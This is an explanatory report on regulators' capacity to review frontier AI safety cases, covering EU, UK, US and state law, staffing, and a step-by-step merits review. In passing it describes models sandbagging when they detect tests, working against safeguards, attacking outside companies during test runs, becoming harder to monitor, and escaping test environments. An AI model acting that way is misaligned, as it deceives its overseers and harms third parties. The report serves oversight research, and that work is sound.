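# Regulator capacity and expertise to review frontier AI safety cases

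## What a safety case is and which public bodies could review one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aerospace and other hazardous industries have written them for decades, sometimes because a regulator will not let them operate without one. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have been adapting the practice to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

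A nuclear safety case goes to an inspectorate whose engineers can redo the calculations. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. A few public bodies test or supervise AI models, but their powers differ greatly, and it is unclear whether any of them could tell a sound safety case from a well-written but unsound one.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept. The evidence is the test results, design records and operating data. The argument explains why the evidence, if true, makes the claim true.

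Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and cites as evidence that the model failed every exercise in a set of hacking tests. The developer then has to show that the exercises were easier than a real attack, that the testers gave the model decent tools and enough attempts, and that the model performed as well as it could. The claim could be false even if the test results are accurate, for instance if the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason, such as this one, that a step in the case might fail.

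Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for this kind of cyber case, which puts evidence directly under the claim of no risk, with no reasoning in between. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body and a likely reviewer of real cases, wrote the template. It was an early sketch, and its critics work at the University of York, in the older safety-engineering tradition they want AI developers to follow. The omission is still a real fault, because the defeaters apply to the missing reasoning.

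The simplest argument a developer can make is that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but this argument stops working as models improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the researcher Righetti's point that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous capability, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. Once the model passes, the developer has to argue that something else prevents the harm. The leading developers have already reached this point for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on outside companies during test runs, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. UK AISI researchers have also sketched an "AI control" safety case for this harder situation, in which the developer argues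 that its safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and under regulations made in 1992, operators could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, had accepted its case.

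Safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets an acceptable level of risk and the company explains how its particular plant or platform meets it. The company has to find the hazards itself and show that it has dealt with them, without anyone else first having to prove the platform dangerous. Under a detailed rulebook, the company only has to comply with the listed requirements, and a hazard missing from the list is the regulator's omission.

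*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI, starting from the premise that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Miotti and Wasil, campaigners whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, go further and want the onus on developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti instead assumes that policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous before they can intervene, and he would design tests dramatic enough to persuade them.

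The disagreement over who carries the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever carries it loses those cases. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive because small changes to the wording of a test can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose system might cause harm.

Reviewers still have substantial work to do when the burden is on the developer. Each case is built differently, so they have to follow the developer's own reasoning instead of working down a fixed list. The burden also has force only if someone can refuse approval. The Health and Safety Executive can stop an offshore platform from operating, but an AI developer can generally release a model even if its safety case convinces nobody outside the company.

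### Three depths of review

"Reviewing" a safety case can mean any of three jobs, which call for very different people.

In a **completeness check**, the reviewer checks that the document exists and has the parts it should have. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, did something similar on 29 August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An official can see that a summary is missing without knowing how a model works.

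In a **process check**, the reviewer establishes whether the developer did what its own procedures, or a code it signed, commit it to do. For example, the EU's code of practice commits a provider to settle who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CONNECT, the Commission department that houses the AI Office, turns that commitment into a detailed checklist. An auditor could work through much of it with the organisation chart and the committee minutes, but a company could satisfy every item and still be badly wrong about what its model can do.

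In a **merits review**, the reviewer judges whether the argument is sound and the evidence true. In the cyber example, the reviewer has to decide whether the exercises were hard enough, rerun a sample of them, and read transcripts for signs that the model held back. This requires people who could have built the tests themselves, and it is the level of review for which public bodies' capacity is in doubt.

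Some of what a merits reviewer needs may never appear in the file. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to documents is necessary but insufficient, because a provider also decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule compels it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would show a reviewer which choices to question, but someone would still have to judge whether, for example, stopping the tests in a given week was reasonable.

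Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that nobody examines at this depth, calling them bureaucratic exercises that rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached. The AI researcher Greenblatt has objected to AI safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is only partly reassuring, since safety engineers coined "paper safety" for failures in their own industries.

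Their larger criticism is that most AI safety cases so far justify release on the ground that the developer could not find a problem in the finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. If the same standard applies to AI, a reviewer who first sees the model a few weeks before launch would miss most of the evidence.

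### The public bodies and their powers

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, impose conditions or penalties, or block a product. An evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models, usually by voluntary agreement, and has no power to approve or forbid them. The difference is not obvious from the bodies' names.

| Body | Kind | What it can do about a frontier model |
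|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Evaluation institute | Test models by agreement with the developer |
| CAISSI, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI until autumn 2026, the US AI Safety Institute before mid-2025) | Evaluation institute | Test models that developers share voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Demand documents, run its own evaluations, request corrective measures; the Commission can impose fines |
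| US state agencies, with California's as the leading example | Regulator | Receive incident reports (Office of Emergency Services); seek civil penalties in court (Attorney General) |
| Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ | Neither | Contribute classified knowledge of cyber and weapons threats |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the letters of 29 August included a separate set to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. By 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But a provider can release a model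 without waiting for the Office to accept a safety case, so the Office would usually be judging a product already in use.

UK AISI made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its staff have published several of the templates that other researchers now debate, but it has no power to refuse approval. In a 2024 statement that Scholefield and colleagues quote, the institute wrote that evaluations, its main tool, cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", meaning they cannot give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

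CAISSI has a part in the US administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, but its standing is the least settled. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. A month later AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money. The end of publication may be the greater loss for a merits review, because outsiders can no longer check how well the centre does its work.

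The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a developer's policy blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few to review, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

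### How far developers write safety cases today

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy containing that commitment. In 2025, developers intended such cases for internal readers, namely their boards, safety councils and, at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group that reported to the leadership.

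Documents written for regulators have so far been more general than safety cases. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. A framework describes how a company handles risk across its models, while a safety case has to argue that one particular system is safe enough.

OpenAI moved closer to the second kind of document on 28 September 2026, when it stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI safety cases could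 yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

The guidelines are stricter than that wording suggests. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case has to cover alignment training, model containment and live monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the case's contents, and any discovery that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

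On paper, this is a merits review that includes a search for defeaters, and it starts during development, when the York researchers say a safety case should start. It is also entirely in-house, because the people with the veto work for the company that wants the model. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the measures would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the field far ahead of where it stood.

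Within days OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, a former team leader at UK AISI. She had co-led the company's safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that she, Korbak and Balesni published after losing their jobs. They warned that the dismissals would make staff afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

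By 18 November OpenAI had included safety cases in its list of new processes. The list appears in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, all private rather than public bodies, whose first studies are to complement its safety cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are the kind of claims a safety case makes, and Apollo will check them against evidence from inside OpenAI.

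The newest proposal would extend the duty to the whole industry. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

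As of that date, the EU AI Office was not publicly known to have accepted or rejected a frontier safety case. UK AISI and CAISI have no power to do either.

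## What the laws in force require public bodies to review

Under the laws in the EU, California and New York, public bodies receive safety documents about frontier models, but developers can release the models without official approval. The documents differ considerably, as do officials' powers to act on an unconvincing one. The EU's arrangement is the most demanding, and one of its documents is close to a safety case.

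### The EU's model reports

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and could do large-scale harm to the EU's market or society. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

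The commitment to file an argument that the model is safe comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers may rely on to show that they comply with Article 55. The article itself does not require such an argument. The Code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), commits signatories to give the AI Office two documents.

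The first is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers the company's whole approach. It defines tiers of risk, explains which risks the company will accept and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when one of the company's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office might therefore have about a week to read it before launch.

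The second, the Model Report, covers one model and is the closest equivalent to a safety case in current law. The provider must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list conditions under which that justification would fail. In a safety case, these conditions would be called defeaters. The provider must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, include any reports by outside evaluators, and set out how it plans to develop the model over the following six months. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain why. It must also tell the Office about developments that could weaken its safeguards, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

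The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories can take up to 15 business days longer if they send an interim report at once and the Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification but can leave out the account of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' findings. The Office may therefore have the claim and the argument without much of the evidence for up to three weeks after launch.

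Reports also need regular rereading because signatories have to update them. A signatory must update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will be released in less than a month. It must also finish an update before releasing a deliberate change to the model that undermines the original justification. With roughly five frontier laboratories, the six-month rule alone could produce about ten updates a year, on top of the reports on new models.

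Incident reports have shorter deadlines. Signatories have two days to report that their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report has to include a root cause analysis, which someone at the Office should be able to follow and, if necessary, dispute.

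Under Article 55, a provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta refused to sign, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Politico. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission warns such companies in its guidelines to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. These companies may also be the hardest to review, because the Office first has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is as good as the Code's. Under the Code's own terms, even a signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

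### What the Commission can do with a report it doubts

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office had been holding these dialogues for a year before it gained those powers on 2 August 2026.

The first formal power is to demand documents. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act already requires and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to make such a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

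If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert. The European Commission can ask for access through an API (the interface outside software uses to query a model) or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

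Article 93 then allows the European Commission to ask the provider to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it does so, the provider can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

All of this is backed by fines, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for companies that withhold information or deny access, but the amended article applies the same cap to every infringement, including giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model.

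The Commission can in effect reject a company's safety argument, as well as punish a missing document. The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could fine a company whose safeguards were inadequate even if its report was complete and truthful.

The Commission can request new safeguards on grounds of systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Before fining a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission therefore bears the burden of proof and needs evidence strong enough to withstand challenges from the company's experts and then in court.

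### Who reads the reports in Brussels

The work falls mainly to the safety unit, A3, one of six units in the European Commission's AI Office. Counts of its staff in mid-2026 range from about 35 to just over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a reply to the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a count of 36 on 28 July, and tportal reported 37 officials.

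Even the highest of these figures, 40 people, is small for the task. That is eight people for each of the five leading laboratories. Those eight would have to cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, as well as handle incident reports and companies outside the leading five. A team of that size could read a Model Report closely but would struggle to reproduce the main tests behind several reports, especially if they arrived in the same month.

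The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, tportal reported. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms and technology policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. A manager needs that experience less than a reviewer does, if he has specialists to rely on. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names several early recruits with relevant experience, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND and a former member of UK AISI.

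Reports of the planned expansion differ slightly. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* described about 40 contract posts that would become available during 2027, shared between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which then had 71 people between them. Both reports probably describe the same recruitment, in which case the new staff had not started work when enforcement began.

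Outside estimates of what the Office needs are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the AI researcher Théophile Touzet put the number of staff working on the most powerful models at about 35, and the article reported that the job would probably take more than 150. These accounts give no workload calculation for either staffing target, so the targets are better evidence of a large shortfall than of its exact size.

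The safety unit can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can raise alerts and its members can carry out evaluations, but they are advisers with other jobs, and the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to Politis. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides further support. The Commission has also bought in expertise. A 2025 call for tenders offered about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety, with separate lots for risks such as cyber offence and loss of control.

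The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, has meanwhile expanded the Office's responsibilities to include supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Much of that work may go to the compliance unit, but it will compete for the same money and managers. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has the opposite concern, and told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control at the expense of other risks.

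### The first requests for information

The Office used its new power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be when the letters were sent, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office. Virkkunen wrote about the enforcement effort on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

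The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, under the rules for AI systems a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for answering falsely. But providers of general-purpose models come under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

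The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed, in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more substantive follow-up questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

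An official can count the incidents in a reply, but judging whether a company can still monitor its model takes someone who understands how the monitoring works and how a model might evade it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and evaluation results.

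To build some of that capacity, the Commission is working on secure test environments where it could examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by Heise. In May, three months before its powers took effect, the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. OpenAI had offered access to a cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. The Commission can now compel access, but it still needs a secure place to run tests and staff to run them.

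The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, but that no early proceedings ended in a fine during the first year. He adds that the platform team was larger and had years of experience in competition enforcement. By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

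### California: published documents and confidential summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which it defines as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 requires these companies to publish a framework on their websites explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report there, summarising their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. The law does not require any agency to read or approve either document.

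The company must send confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares the state for earthquakes and wildfires. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The company must also report any critical safety incident to the office confidentially within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

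The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports. From 2027 it must also give the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary. It has no power to find a company's safety argument inadequate and order changes. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek civil penalties in court of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or report, making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

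In September 2026 California added two laws that concern outside reviewers. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. When a state uses private auditors, its staff need to be able to tell competent ones from incompetent ones. A registry helps with that only if someone checks the auditors' qualifications and work.

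### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. Unlike the Office of Emergency Services, the department has long experience of examining regulated companies, although little of that experience concerns anything like a frontier model.

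New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, can sue over missing reports and false statements. On 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to lead this work, called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET), according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will provide technical expertise to investigations throughout her office. The office has also encouraged AI company employees to come forward as whistleblowers.

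Frontier models will take up only part of ASSET's time. Its stated priorities are data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and New York also has new rules on chatbots for children. Crowell & Moring's account gives no headcount or budget, so it is unclear whether ASSET will have staff who can rerun a developer's tests.

Illinois goes further on outside checks. From 2028, SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, whether or not an incident or complaint has drawn attention to them. If the audits are only process checks, the state will still not know whether a developer's procedures make its model safe.

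### Whether disclosure laws need little expertise

The routine work of enforcing a law that mainly requires disclosure needs few experts. A lawyer can see that a framework is missing from a website or that an incident report came in late. Lawyers can also establish that a company ignored its own procedures if they have an organisation chart, internal emails and the power to compel testimony. There are few frontier developers, so there are few documents to chase.

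False statements are harder to prove. Suppose a developer concludes from its published test results that its model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. To show that this is materially misleading, the Attorney General would have to show that the tests were too easy, or that the company knew of results pointing the other way. An insider could supply evidence of what the company knew, but showing that the tests were too easy requires a merits review, with the developer's scientists testifying for the other side. The Attorney General can hire experts once a lawsuit has begun, as litigators regularly do, but someone has to suspect the statement first.

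Technical staff also need to read incident reports, and to do so quickly. If a model has broken out of its test environment, the agency cannot warn anyone until it works out whether the cause was one badly configured server or something that could also happen with other companies' models.

The state laws also require less expertise because they leave out the hardest question, which is whether a developer's safety argument is sound. A California developer with a weak safety argument can comply with SB 53 as long as it publishes an honest framework, follows it faithfully and reports its incidents on time. State officials don't have to judge the argument because the law gives them no power to act on their conclusion, and hiring more engineers would not change that without a change in the law.

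EU law, by contrast, makes the adequacy of a company's safeguards a legal question, and the Commission can act on the answer. The claim that disclosure laws need little expertise therefore applies reasonably well to California but poorly to the EU.

### Federal law has not displaced the state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

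Neither appears to have happened to the frontier laws by late 2026. On 27 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring was still advising developers to prepare for the RAISE Act to take effect in January. It described the New York, California and Illinois laws together as a "de facto national standard" for reporting on safety and critical incidents. SB 53 itself lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own.

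The law could change in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to pursue federal legislation on AI. A federal law might adopt the states' disclosure rules, replace them with stronger ones, or bar states from regulating frontier models. The table shows the law as it stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law | What a public body receives | When | Who handles it | Power over the safety argument |
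|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework, Model Report, incident reports | Framework before release; Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office safety unit, about 35 to 40 people in mid-2026, with a 60-member scientific panel | Can dispute it after release, test the model, request safeguards or withdrawal, and impose fines |
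| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, incident reports; other documents go on the company's website | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General for enforcement | None over a weak but honest argument; penalties for missing or false statements and for breaking the company's own framework |
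| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Information about outside reviewers, including an auditor registry | Signed September 2026 | State authorities, alongside private reviewers | Concerned with who reviews, more than with the state's own view of a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration, incident reports; safety measures are public | Registration from November 2026; other duties from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General's ASSET unit | No approval before release; lawsuits over missing reports and false statements |
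| Illinois SB 315 | Safety and incident reporting, with independent audits | Audits every year from 2028 | Independent auditors carry out the yearly examination | Depends on how deeply the auditors examine the argument |

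## How a reviewer tests a safety case, step by step

To dispute a Model Report, the EU AI Office would have to find where the developer's argument fails and show why. Frontier AI has no settled method for this. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) knew of no standardised guidelines for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. They borrowed Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general. Its users build the best argument that a system is safe, search for everything that could be wrong with that argument, and then decide whether the remaining doubts are tolerable.

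Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the cyber template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the same template that the York researchers criticised for missing reasoning. The template argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls an "inability argument". The leading models are now too capable for this argument, but it is still the easiest kind to review. A merits review of it would take eight steps.

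### 1. Fix the claim and its scope

The template's main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Before testing that, a reviewer has to know which version of the model the developer means, which tools come with it, and whether customers can download it. Downloads matter because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

"Unacceptable" is harder to define. Goemans and colleagues describe the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. They also assume someone else has already set it, after weighing the model's benefits. A reviewer therefore needs a threshold from the law, the regulator or the developer's own framework before starting.

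The word "deploying" also leaves out a lot, including testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that attacked outside companies did so during test runs, so a case built on this template could have been sound without covering those attacks.

Developers sometimes get the scope wrong themselves. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and narrowed the report's claims three days later. The corrected version states that certain passages cover only risks from failures like those already found in this model, and that testers attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A reviewer who approved the first version would have approved broader claims than Anthropic intended.

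This step needs a reviewer who reads precisely and knows how customers will use the product. A weak review ends in a verdict such as "the model is safe", which is broader than anything the developer tested.

### 2. Redraw the argument as a tree

The reviewer next lays out the argument so that each claim sits above the claims or evidence that support it. In simplified form, the template looks like this:

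- Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - It gives attackers no significant help with conventional attacks.
    - It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
      - It scores no higher than an apprentice on exercises in finding weaknesses.
      - It scores no higher than an apprentice on exercises in exploiting them.
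      - The exercises and pass marks reflect real attacks, and the testers brought out the model's full ability.
  - It poses no risk of novel attacks, because the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. They stand in for real attacks because they are safe to run and easy to mark.

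Each move down the tree depends on an assumption, which Barrett and colleagues call a side-claim. The template gives no evidence for several side-claims. One of them, that every attack is either conventional or novel, needs none because it is true by definition. Another is that a model can score below its true ability only if the testers did too little to bring that ability out or the model deliberately underperformed. A reviewer should mark this second side-claim as a gap because it is not true by definition.

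Barrett and colleagues used invented figures to fill in part of the branch on novel attacks. They supposed that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. Once that assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask whether a weekend would delay the response.

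Safety engineers routinely do this kind of work, and anyone with good training in logic could do it too. They would notice, for example, if "uplift" meant something stricter at the top of the argument tree than at the bottom. In a weak review, the reviewer follows the developer's headings in order and never identifies which assumption would undermine the main claim if it were false.

### 3. List the defeaters for each step

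Defeaters can work in three ways. Some contradict a claim, for instance a report that someone has already used the model to break into a power company. Others discredit the evidence, such as the possibility that testers under pressure to launch chose exercises that the model was bad at. A third kind shows that the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, if a hostile state has a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, the model's scores after training on public examples do not show what that state could get it to do.

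Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, including the commercial pressure on a developer not to shut down its own model. These also have to be resolved, because under Assurance 2.0 a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

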